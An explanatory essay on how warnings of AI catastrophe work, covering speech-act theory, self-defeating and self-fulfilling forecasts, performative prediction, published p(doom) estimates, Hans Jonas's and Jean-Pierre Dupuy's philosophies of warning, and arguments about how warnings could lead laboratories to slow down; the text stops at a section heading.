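# How warnings of catastrophe are used to motivate preventive action on advanced AI

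## How a warning of disaster differs from a prediction

Many researchers, company leaders and politicians argue for safety measures on artificial intelligence (AI) by warning of a catastrophe. The dangers they describe range from AI-designed biological weapons to the loss of human control over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. Most of them hope to be wrong. They want their warnings to make governments, companies and the public act, and if enough of them do so in time, the catastrophe will not happen.

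Warnings of disaster are hard to judge by what happens afterward, because they can lead people to prevent the disaster. A weather forecaster who predicts rain on a day that stays dry has made a mistake. But if an engineer warns that a bridge is about to fall and the city closes and repairs it in response, the engineer has not made a mistake, even though the bridge is still standing.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. Coxon accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Researchers call this kind of estimate a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause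 human extinction or a comparable disaster.

### Three kinds of statement

Suppose a doctor tells a patient who smokes that the patient has a 15% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years. (The percentages here are made up.) If that number allows for the chance that the patient will quit, it is a prediction, a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that takes into account how people will respond. If the doctor instead says the chance is 25% if the patient keeps smoking, that is a conditional forecast, a statement of what will happen if some condition holds. It leaves open whether the patient will keep smoking. If the doctor says, with or without a number, that the patient is heading for a heart attack, and says it to make the patient quit, that is a warning, a statement that a harm is coming or possible, made so that the people who hear it will prevent it.

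The AI debate includes predictions, conditional forecasts and warnings. Hubinger's figure reads as a prediction. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and joined its board that September, offered a conditional forecast. Christiano expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it". Coxon's post was a warning. Hubinger's statement also served as a warning, since it came in support of Coxon. Axios reported that people outside the laboratories increasingly hear such numbers as a safety alarm.

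Philosophers study the difference in speech-act theory, which deals with what people do by saying something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* lists warnings and predictions separately, alongside requests, promises and apologies. John Searle set out the conditions for a warning in a 1969 book, also called *Speech Acts*. The speaker must be talking about a future event or state that is against the hearer's interest, and it must not be obvious to both of them that it will occur. A sincere speaker believes that it is against the hearer's interest, and by issuing the warning the speaker vouches for that. A prediction only has to be about a future event or state, so an astronomer can predict an eclipse that harms nobody.

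Searle did not think that a warning has to be an attempt to make the hearer take evasive action. In a later paper on classifying speech acts, he wrote that the definitions of many of the most important kinds include no intended effect on the hearer. Still, hearers usually take a warning to mean that they can do something, because there is little reason to warn people of a harm that they can neither avert nor prepare for. When a doctor informs a patient of an untreatable disease, few people would call it a warning. Searle also thought that most warnings probably have the hypothetical form "unless you do this, that will happen". Warnings about AI mostly fit this pattern, even where the speaker leaves out the "unless".

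According to *Threats, Warnings, and Assertions*, an article on how to classify these acts, an unconditional warning is generally an assertion, while a conditional one combines several acts. Someone who asserts that AI will kill everyone is responsible for the truth of that claim and will look wrong if it doesn't happen. Someone who says that AI will kill everyone if companies build a certain kind of system asserts a link between two events and advises against the first. If the companies hold back, the claim is neither refuted nor tested. This protects the speaker but makes it harder for others to judge whether the speaker deserved belief.

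### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard account of how a public prediction can change the events it describes. He observed that the prediction becomes a new element in the situation. Karl Marx had predicted that wealth would concentrate and that workers would sink deeper into misery. Socialists spread the message, workers organised, and their unions slowed the process. This is a self-defeating forecast, one that becomes false because people react to it.

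Twelve years later, Merton (1948) took up the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, a forecast that becomes true because people react to it. Merton's example is an invented bank in 1932 that is sound and has plenty of cash. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and the bank fails because enough depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money. Merton also describes a student who worries about failing an examination instead of studying for it, and two nations that believe war is "inevitable" and arm against each other until it breaks out. The essay mentions self-defeating forecasts only in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy".

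Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false. In his example, a rumour that a bank will fail causes the failure of a bank that would otherwise have survived for years. Whoever spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof of having been right, a result Merton called a "reign of error". A self-defeating forecast can instead appear wrong because people acted on it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then appears to have been inaccurate. Emergency planners call this the preparedness paradox. The outcome alone therefore does not show whether a prediction was correct, which *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) treats as a difficulty for social science in general.

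Which of the two happens depends a good deal on how people respond to what they expect of each other. Palacio-Vera separates "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic jams are hermits, since they take another road if they expect everyone else on the main one. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Among people willing to contribute to a common good, hermits contribute when it is in peril, and trackers contribute if others do. A forecast that nobody will restrain a dangerous technology therefore gives hermits a reason to step in and trackers a reason not to.

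### Predicting accurately when people react

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. If a forecaster corrects a prediction for people's reaction to it, people react to the corrected prediction too, and so on without end. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about markets, showed that this conclusion does not follow.

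Let p be the probability of disaster that a forecaster announces, and let r(p) be the probability of disaster after people have heard the announcement and reacted. The announcement is accurate only where r(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point, and one always exists if r is continuous, meaning that the risk never jumps when the announcement changes slightly. On a graph of r(p), a fixed point is where the curve meets the diagonal line on which the resulting risk equals the announced risk. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, so a curve without jumps must meet the diagonal somewhere. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to many variables.

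In an invented example, a forecaster announces that a disaster has probability p, and the actual risk becomes r(p) = 0.4 − 0.35p. If people hear that there is no danger, they do nothing and the risk is 40%. The more probable they hear the disaster is, the more they do to prevent it. The forecast is accurate when p = 0.4 − 0.35p, which gives p = 0.4/1.35, or about 30%. A forecaster who announces 40%, the true risk without action, prompts people to reduce the risk to 26% and so has overstated it. Announcing certain disaster reduces the risk to 5%, if everyone believes the announcement.

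If the slope is positive instead, so that r(p) = 0.4 + 0.35p, a higher forecast makes the event more likely, as in Merton's example of the two nations. The table shows both cases.

| Announced risk | Resulting risk if people take precautions: r(p) = 0.4 − 0.35p | Resulting risk if people make matters worse: r(p) = 0.4 + 0.35p |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 29.6% | 29.6% (accurate) | 50.4% |
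| 40% | 26.0% | 54.0% |
| 61.5% | 18.5% | 61.5% (accurate) |
| 100% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

If people respond by taking precautions, the accurate announcement leaves a risk of about 30%, and a false one leaves 5%, so anyone who cares only about averting the disaster has a reason to exaggerate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of machine-learning research, notes the same split between the need for accuracy and the wish to influence events, and mentions medicine, where doctors often predict an illness in order to prevent it. If people respond by making matters worse, the safest announcement is that there is nothing to fear, which is also inaccurate.

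The assumption that everyone believes the announcement matters a great deal. Suppose that people who disbelieve it behave as if they had heard nothing. If only 40% of people believe an announcement of certain disaster, the risk falls to 26%, no lower than if everyone had believed an announcement of 40%. If only 20% believe it, the risk is 33%, and the accurate forecast, widely believed, would have done more good. Belief also changes which forecast is accurate. If half the public believes whatever the forecaster announces, the accurate number is 34% instead of 30%. Palacio-Vera makes this objection to the 1954 theorem. Each degree of public belief has its own correct prediction, and to find it the forecaster has to know how people will react and how much they will believe the forecast, so a correct prediction may exist that no forecaster ever finds.

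The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a correct prediction is possible if the forecaster's successive corrections settle down. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this misunderstands the theorem. In the example above, the corrections do settle, going from 40% to 26%, 31%, 29% and then 30%. But suppose people react far more strongly, with r(p) = 0.9 − 1.5p and zero as the lowest possible risk. Announcing 90% cuts the risk to zero, announcing zero raises it back to 90%, and the corrections alternate between the two forever. Announcing 36% would still be accurate, and a forecaster who could work out the curve beforehand could do so immediately.

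Institutions often act on thresholds, so it is a strong assumption that risk changes continuously with the announced forecast. A government might ignore any forecast risk up to 30% and launch a full programme against anything higher, leaving the actual risk at 40% if it does nothing and 5% if it acts. No single forecast would then be accurate, because any forecast up to 30% would be too low and any higher one would be too high. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructs a case of this kind and shows that a forecaster can still be right on average by picking at random between two numbers on either side of the jump. In the government example, the forecaster would announce 30% five times in seven and very slightly more than 30% the other two times.

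Perdomo also proves that an algorithm can learn such predictions from experience, whatever form the reaction to them takes. Its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so quadrupling the cases halves the error. This is useful to a hospital or a school, which sees thousands of outcomes, but it is little help with human extinction, which nobody will ever be able to observe repeatedly. In economics, where this literature began, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved markets a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

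### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine-learning researchers now study the same problem as "performative prediction". The term comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, which looks at models whose predictions lead to decisions that change the outcome. Its opening example is a bank that judges a borrower risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), uses the term for both of Merton's types.

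Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two desirable properties of a prediction that affects outcomes. A prediction is stable if it fits the outcomes it brings about at least as well as any other prediction would. It is optimal if it has the lowest error when each candidate is tested on the outcomes that candidate would bring about. In their example, a coin's bias shifts with the prediction. If μ measures the original bias and ε the strength of the shift, the stable prediction is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). The two agree only when ε is zero, meaning that the prediction has no effect.

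In the disaster example, each announcement is scored by its squared error, which is the square of the gap between the announced probability and the outcome, counting a disaster as 1 and its absence as 0. The stable announcement, 29.6%, is accurate and has an average squared error of 0.209. The optimal announcement is about 34%, with an error of 0.206. It overstates the risk, which drops to 28%, but it scores slightly better because disasters become rarer and rare events are easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only that the prediction error is lowest. Announcing 100% reduces the danger most, but its error is 0.95.

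*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes settings in which the methods for finding a stable prediction arrive at the one with the highest error. In an example that Perdomo constructs, the probability of the event always ends up within one percentage point of the forecast. A forecaster who stays around 50% is accurate to within that point, but the event keeps a roughly 50% chance of happening. A forecast of zero would have reduced that chance to 1%. If the event were a disaster, the forecast of zero would be far preferable, even though the 50% forecast was well calibrated.

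Perdomo's remedy is to consider more carefully what a prediction is for. One can replace the error score with a score that rewards a particular outcome, as a person who warns in order to avert a disaster has in effect done. This shows that accuracy and helpfulness are separate tests, and that a statement can pass either one and fail the other. It does not justify exaggeration, because the model includes only one announcement, while real experts speak repeatedly to people who remember what they said before.

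### What a p(doom) leaves unsaid

Axios lists several well-known estimates besides Hubinger's. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk's estimate has gone up to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These numbers circulate without the speaker's assumptions about what other people will do.

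In the worked example, a speaker could honestly put the risk at 40%, meaning the risk if nobody acts, or at 30%, meaning the risk after the expected response. The first figure is a conditional forecast and the second is a prediction, but to a hearer both sound like "the chance of disaster". They are easy to confuse, and the confusion can do harm. Someone who hears 30% and relaxes because the experts expect others to deal with the problem helps to remove the precautions on which the 30% figure depends.

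In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on risks to humanity's long-term future, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in ten, and the total from all sources at one in six. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through a collapse or dystopia from which there is no recovery. He wrote that his estimates already "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together". They would have been substantially higher under business as usual, roughly double for the total risk, but Ord thought such figures would overstate the chance that the catastrophe actually happens. His one in ten is therefore a prediction that allows for preventive action, and it understates the risk of doing nothing.

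*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a 2020 post, points out that Ord never says exactly which AI catastrophes his one-in-ten estimate covers. It might cover only systems that seize power for goals of their own. It might also include systems that make a disastrous mistake while trying to obey, faithfully serve a malicious owner, or unsettle nuclear strategy as a side effect. The figures that Axios collected also refer to different events, such as "extinction" and things going "really, really badly", and only Hubinger's comes with a date.

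An estimate of risk can fall because people reduced the danger or because the danger was smaller than they had thought. Ord later wrote that the existential risk from climate change had fallen for both reasons. People had acted, so expected emissions were lower than under business as usual. Scientists had also narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which showed that the worst outcomes had been less likely all along. If AI researchers lower their p(doom) figures, the public will need to know the reason, because the first would suggest that the warnings worked and the second that they overstated the danger.

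A speaker could remove most of the ambiguity by stating the event, the date and two numbers, the risk if nothing changes and the risk given the response the speaker expects. The difference between the numbers would show how much the speaker thinks action can reduce the risk. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes something close to this for a planned worldwide forecasting platform. Each forecast would carry its time horizon and conditions, and the platform would label the most likely future separately from scenarios that users build on their own assumptions.

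Speakers who understand the difference between a warning and a prediction still disagree about what they should say. Some think they should warn of the worst, as the philosophers Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued in different ways, and would judge a warning by how much danger remains after it. Others think they should only forecast accurately and let their listeners decide what to do, which is closer to the aim of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025. Critics of the debate's tone and content argue that warnings of catastrophe do harm, because they mislead people or because the reaction to them makes matters worse. Still others think institutions should prepare without relying on any forecast, so that the risk is lower whatever anyone announces.

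## The philosophical case for acting on the worst forecast

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born American philosopher, gave the best-known argument for giving the worst forecast priority over all others. He made it in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Jonas feared that growing production, consumption and population would lead to a slow ecological disaster, and that biologists would remake human beings.

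### Why Jonas put the bad forecast first

*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), an early version of the argument, starts from a change in what people can do. For most of history, people could not upset the balance of nature, and the good or harm they did fell mostly on those near them, so they could behave well without knowing much about the future. Modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born. Its effects add up, many are irreversible, and each step changes the conditions for the next, so past experience is a poor guide.

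People's power to act has therefore outgrown their ability to predict the results. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to learn as much as they can about the consequences of their actions. He also thought they would never learn enough to know the final consequences, and that this ignorance was itself a reason for restraint.

Older moral rules did not tell people to keep humanity in existence. Immanuel Kant's test asks whether a person can, without contradiction, will that everyone act on the same principle. Jonas pointed out that one can will the end of humanity without contradiction, so he proposed a separate commandment: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He tried to derive it from biology, arguing that living things have purposes and that having purposes is good in itself. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics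 of the Future, and Precaution*, finds that Jonas never really established the rational metaphysics this requires. The rest of the argument doesn't need that metaphysics, provided one agrees that humanity ought to continue.

Jonas drew a practical rule from the size of the stakes and the weakness of foresight: "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Dinneen's 2014 *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). The rule rests on the axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 99% chance of permanently doubling everyone's income and a 1% chance of killing everyone. If today's world counts as 1, the doubled one as 2 and extinction as 0, the project is worth 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 on average, so someone who maximises the average would go ahead. Jonas would refuse, even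 if the risk were one in a million. Guillaume explains that, for Jonas, the mere possibility of the worst case is enough, whatever its probability.

Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear". A heuristic is an aid to discovery, and he thought people often discover what they value only when they see they could lose it. One of his examples was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a state that breeds and drugs its citizens into contentment. Readers who recoil from that society learn something about which human qualities they want to preserve.

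Unlike the fear of a violent death, fear of a distant harm does not come by itself. In 1972 Jonas thought that fear would fail to restrain people when the consequences were remote. He thought only awe of the sacred could do so, and religion had lost its hold on them. By 1979 he had decided that people could cultivate the fear they needed. Their first duty was to imagine what might happen to later generations, and their second was to let the thought move them. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, quotes him calling fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search for goodness, though not the last, and notes that Jonas did not want it to paralyse action.

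Jonas's heuristic of imagining disasters to find out what we value is easier to defend than the rule of acting on the worst forecast. The heuristic doesn't require the disasters to be likely, and Jonas himself said that his scenarios served as illustrations, not proofs. But most people would want to know how likely a disaster is before deciding whether to give up a technology. Readers can learn to value freedom from *Brave New World*, for example, but they would need to know more to decide whether to ban a particular drug.

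Jonas also defended people who raise the alarm. He wrote that it would be "the height of injustice" to deride them later because things did not turn out so badly. They prophesied doom to avert it, and "to have been wrong may have been their merit". The word "may" is important because people who warn of a danger that never existed also turn out to be wrong, without having prevented anything. Jonas gave a good reason not to judge alarmists by the outcome alone, but they still need to have had grounds for the alarm.

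### Anders's Noah

Günther Anders (1902–1992), who had studied with Jonas at Marburg, told a story about a man who predicts a catastrophe in order to be proved wrong. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy quotes it in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a person mourning a child or a wife may wear, and goes into the city. A crowd asks him who has died. Noah answers that many have, and that the dead are the people in the crowd. When they ask when it happened, he says, "Tomorrow." After the flood nobody will be left to mourn, so he has come to mourn tomorrow's dead today. That evening a carpenter offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false", and a roofer soon joins them.

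In Anders's story, Noah gives the crowd no new information. They have heard about the flood many times. Two of them are finally moved when Noah describes it as a loss that has already happened, though Anders does not say how many others stayed at home.

In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) argues that researchers who study human extinction today have taken up problems that Anders, Martin Heidegger and Hannah Arendt had already analysed, and that this is especially clear in fears about AI.

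### Knowing of a danger without believing in it

Dupuy built his theory of "enlightened doomsaying" on Anders's story. He thinks people fail to act on warnings because they do not believe what they know. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that before Germany declared war on France in 1914, war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, described how many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform there. Dupuy also cites an English researcher who found that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. If that is right, people will be slowest to believe in the dangers that would force them to change their whole way of life.

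These examples suggest a weakness, but they all come from disasters that happened. People who dismissed the risk of a disaster that never came, some of them rightly, had no reason to write about it.

Disbelief is also Dupuy's main reason for rejecting the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing serious harm. In his 2005 paper *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he objects that the principle treats uncertainty as the obstacle to action, when it is at most an excuse for inaction. He notes elsewhere that forecasts of global warming by 2100 ranged from two to six degrees Celsius, but that half of this range came from uncertainty about what people would do about emissions, which more climate research could not have removed.

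He thinks the precautionary principle also misunderstands uncertainty, because it refers to the current state of knowledge, as if more research would fill the gap. But an ecosystem can absorb damage with little visible change until it suddenly collapses, so warning signs appear too late. In technical systems, small early accidents can grow until they determine the direction of development. And people who do not know what they are ignorant of cannot tell whether the principle applies to their case. Jonas also thought that this kind of uncertainty would never go away. The precautionary principle calls for provisional measures that governments adjust as science advances, and Guillaume considers it too weak because economic considerations moderate it.

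Dupuy's remaining objection is about blame. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, a person who bets on black has made the right bet even when a white ball comes out. But people blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely, although only luck separates them. Philosophers call this moral luck. Dupuy believes that humanity's technological choices are like the driver's, so later generations will judge them by what happened, not by the odds at the time. This is the least persuasive of his objections, because one can just as well conclude that both drivers behaved equally badly and should be judged by the odds at the time.

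### Jonah and the fixed future

Most people picture the future as a tree that forks at every decision, with only one branch becoming real. On this view, a warning describes a branch that the speaker hopes nobody will take. Dupuy gives the example of Bison Futé, a French traffic service that announces what the roads will be like if drivers do not change their plans. He sees nothing paradoxical in such conditional forecasts, but he objects that people who think in branches can always suppose they are on a safe one.

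A prophet claims to announce the one future that will happen. In the Bible, God orders Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will be overthrown. Jonah first flees, but eventually tells them that the city has forty days left. The people fast and repent, and God spares them. Dupuy believes that Jonah fled because he foresaw that his prophecy would save the city and make him a false prophet.

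Jonah's story has other readings. Jonah himself says he fled because he knew God to be merciful. A Religion News Service commentary concludes that even true prophets secretly want their worst predictions to come true. The medieval scholar Abraham ibn Ezra rejected the idea that Jonah feared for his reputation, because the people of Nineveh would have understood that prophets announce doom to make their hearers repent. If ibn Ezra was right, the Ninevites heard a conditional forecast and there is no paradox. Dupuy worries that a prophecy heard that way may not frighten anyone enough to act.

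Dupuy wants a way for a prophecy like Jonah's to be true and still help prevent the disaster. He proposes "projected time", in which the future is as fixed as the past and anything that will never happen is impossible. People's expectations shape their actions, and those actions bring about the future they expected, so past and future form a loop. A forecaster has to find a future that will still come about once people have heard of it, just as an announced risk is accurate only if it equals the risk that results from announcing it. Dupuy's best example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé. The planners used research and consultation to produce an image of the future that was attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to act on, and their acting on it helped make it real.

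According to *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), a critique in the journal *Philosophies*, Dupuy asks only that a theory of time be consistent and useful, and compares choosing one to choosing the most convenient geometry for a problem in physics. He does not insist that time actually works as his theory describes.

### If the disaster is fixed, why act?

French planners could announce a fixed future because people wanted that future. A fixed catastrophe is harder to make sense of, because if people believe the announcement and prevent the catastrophe, it was not fixed, and if they think they cannot prevent it, they have no reason to try. Dupuy accepts that the catastrophe therefore cannot be the fixed future.

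Dupuy's answer is that people should fix on a future in which they avoid the catastrophe, "barring an accident". He writes the chance of the accident as ε (epsilon), which is very small but never zero. Fear of the catastrophe prevents it with probability 1 − ε, but only because some chance of failure remains. If ε were zero, the future would contain no catastrophe to frighten people into being careful. His model is nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War and later, the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the 1960s, concluded that "we lucked out". Dupuy suggests that these near misses may also have protected people from complacency.

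Dupuy insists that the fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence at once, somewhat as a quantum state can combine two states, rather than branching into one or the other. His account of ε has changed. In 2005 he described it as a probability, but in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020) he says that nobody can assign probabilities to this sort of indeterminacy. It is hard to see what the fixed future adds in practice, since someone who believes in ordinary branching time can also think that a small risk of disaster will always remain and that people have to stay careful because of it.

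*Diabolical Diagramming* also reconstructs how a prophecy in projected time could be true without coming true. The prophet picks a later moment and says that by then the disaster will necessarily have happened, rather than predicting the disaster directly. Suppose a prophet says in 2030 that by 2050 a flood will necessarily have happened. If there has been no flood by 2050, the statement becomes false then, but it was still true in 2030. Jonah would therefore have told the truth and saved the city. The reconstruction is consistent, but it changes what "true" means, so that someone who learns in 2030 that the prophecy is true still does not know whether there will be a flood.

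In the 2020 article, Dupuy calls it absurd to regard the catastrophe as certain, and complains that others have attributed that view to him. He criticises the "collapsologists", French writers who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that the collapse was certain to come around 2030, give or take a few years, and that people could now alter its course only marginally. Dupuy thinks that such statements discourage action as much as blind optimism does. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, and that people who are certain of peace grow careless and drift into war.

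The main objection in *Diabolical Diagramming* is political. Enlightened doomsaying requires people to coordinate around one shared picture of the future, and those who profit from fossil fuels have little reason to join in. Some may expect to escape the consequences. The article retells the writer Douglas Rushkoff's account of an hour-long discussion with five wealthy men, one of whom was building a bunker, about how to control their guards after a societal collapse. Anyone who sees how strong the opposition is may lose heart, which Dupuy's theory was supposed to prevent.

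As an alternative, the article draws on another French philosopher, Gilles Deleuze. It proposes that people think of the present as an undecided struggle between several futures, and use well-aimed disruption to weaken whoever is winning. It mentions advice from the climate group Extinction Rebellion on how to block roads in a way that wins over the drivers. This brings back the branching future, but the article argues that when catastrophe is already the likely result, making the outcome less settled can only help. That may hold for climate change as the article describes it, but where a disaster is unlikely, the same disruption could make it more likely.

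### Disasters on both sides

Jonas's rule gives no guidance when catastrophe is forecast for every option. Dupuy himself expects that nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter atom by atom, could help to harness solar energy and could also create enormous new risks. It is possible to imagine nanotechnology destroying the biosphere, but also civilisation collapsing for lack of energy because people gave it up. If a catastrophe only has to be possible for the rule to apply, the rule forbids both using the technology and forgoing it.

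The problem is worse for anyone who, like Ord, counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, because giving up a technology forever could itself be such a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed the concept of existential risk, uses much the same definition, which Hecker quotes. Bostrom has also criticised Jonas as a conservative.

Jonas could deny that a lost improvement is comparable to extinction. A review of the English edition in the *Claremont Review of Books* reports his view that genuine human beings, with their greatness and their wretchedness, have always existed and are not waiting for technology to complete them. This answers people who want a technology to make life better, but not people who need one to survive, for example to stop a plague. Jonas could also say that a society can usually build later what it declines to build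 now, whereas it cannot bring back a species or a climate. This is a good reason for delay unless there is a deadline, as with an approaching asteroid.

Jonas could instead ask for evidence. He wanted his scenarios to come from a "scientific futurology", which would rule out many invented disasters. But if evidence decides which disasters count, likelihood matters after all, and the rule starts to resemble the ordinary weighing of risks.

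A better defence comes from the end of Jonas's book, where he admitted that he was one-sided and appealed to Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault to which one is more prone. He thought that his contemporaries were too inclined to hope. He wrote that there are times when hope and daring should lead, but "Ours is not one of them." On this reading, the priority of the bad forecast is a judgement about the late twentieth century, not a permanent law. That claim is easier to defend, but it implies that a society that had become too fearful would have to lean towards hope.

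### Noble lies and tyranny

Jonas doubted that democracies could restrain themselves. He wrote in 1972 that elected governments answer to the living and that "the non-existent has no lobby". In the book he considered whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might handle an ecological crisis better. In theory, central planning, total power and a morality of frugality gave Marxist states an advantage, but he found that in practice they too pursued economic gain and worshipped technology.

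He also wondered whether leaders would have to use what Plato called a noble lie, a falsehood rulers tell the public for its own good. If the truth is too hard to bear, he wrote, "the good lie must do service". But he called mass deception a dangerous game and preferred to hope that "the grim truth can also inspire".

Scholars disagree about how seriously to take Jonas's remarks on tyranny and the noble lie. Kerry Whiteside concludes that Jonas's reasoning leads to authoritarian rule in the name of ecology, and several others, including Richard Wolin, consider his ethics antidemocratic. Marianna Gensabella Furnari finds the noble lie self-contradictory because it coerces people into a responsibility they should take on freely. Franzini Tibaldeo reads the remarks as provocation and thinks Jonas raised tyranny only to say that people must avoid it. Dinneen goes further and treats the tyranny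 as another frightening scenario, meant to persuade people to consume less while they still have a choice.

Dinneen's reading fits Jonas's method, but Jonas also wrote that the change should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which suggests he accepted compulsion as a last resort. Also, if Jonas described tyranny for its effect on his readers, they have to wonder which of his other warnings he believed. Dinneen places the heuristics of fear between the good lie and the grim truth, since it presents a worst case that is merely possible. He also thinks Jonas hints that public debate may blur the difference between the worst case and the grim truth for a noble purpose.

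Dupuy has a similar difficulty. His lone prophet claims to read a fixed future while secretly allowing for how people will react, and Dupuy calls this a ruse that works better when the hearers don't know about it. He builds his own solution on a more democratic version, in which a group openly agrees to treat a certain future as fixed. This version requires no lie, but everyone involved knows that the fixed future is a convention. His metaphysics cannot establish whether people would fear a catastrophe they had only agreed to treat as fixed, because that is a psychological question.

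## How people who warn about AI expect warnings to produce action

Most people who warn about AI treat the future as open and, unlike Dupuy, rarely ask anyone to believe it is fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice "with some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do, and a warning is one way to change their choices.

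### From alarm to restraint

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Take Action*, a page for volunteers, that political leaders will pay more attention to a policy the more their constituents demand it. Raising awareness "can't save the world on its own", but MIRI considers it an important precursor to a strong policy response. The campaign group ControlAI argues similarly in *How You Can Help* that supporters should tell everybody about the risk, from relatives to heads of government, and press for action, because most politicians do not know about it.

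People who warn about AI expect that when experts state the danger, the public and officials will believe them and demand action. Developers or states would then accept restraint that none of them would accept alone. Any of these steps can fail. If belief, demand and restraint each had a 60% chance of following from the step before (an invented figure), warnings would lead to restraint about one time in five.

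MIRI argues for trying anyway because it sees uncertainty as a reason for caution. An engineer who does not know whether a bridge will collapse should not send vehicles across it, and MIRI sees no reason to hold AI developers to a lower standard. It considers keeping quiet riskier than warning, because companies will keep racing unless someone stops them, and governments will not stop a race whose dangers they have never heard of.

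The last step in the chain is restraint imposed on everyone, because the developers are competing. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

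Whether the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how bad they think a disaster would be. Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to race or slow down. Winning is worth 10 points, a tie 5 and losing 0. The chance of disaster is 20% if both race, 15% if only one does and 2% if neither does. The table shows one laboratory's average score after subtracting the expected loss from a disaster. All the numbers are invented.

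| Cost of a disaster to the laboratory | If the rival slows down | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | slow 4.6, race 7 | slow −3, race 1 | race either way |
| 60 | slow 3.8, race 1 | slow −9, race −7 | do what the rival does |
| 120 | slow 2.6, race −8 | slow −18, race −19 | slow down either way |

A laboratory that rates the danger at 20 will race unless someone forces it to stop. One that rates it at 60 will slow down if it is sure that its rival will too, and one that rates it at 120 will slow down even if its rival doesn't. A warning that makes developers take the danger more seriously can therefore make an agreement easier to reach, even if it doesn't persuade any of them to stop first.

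### Making private worries public

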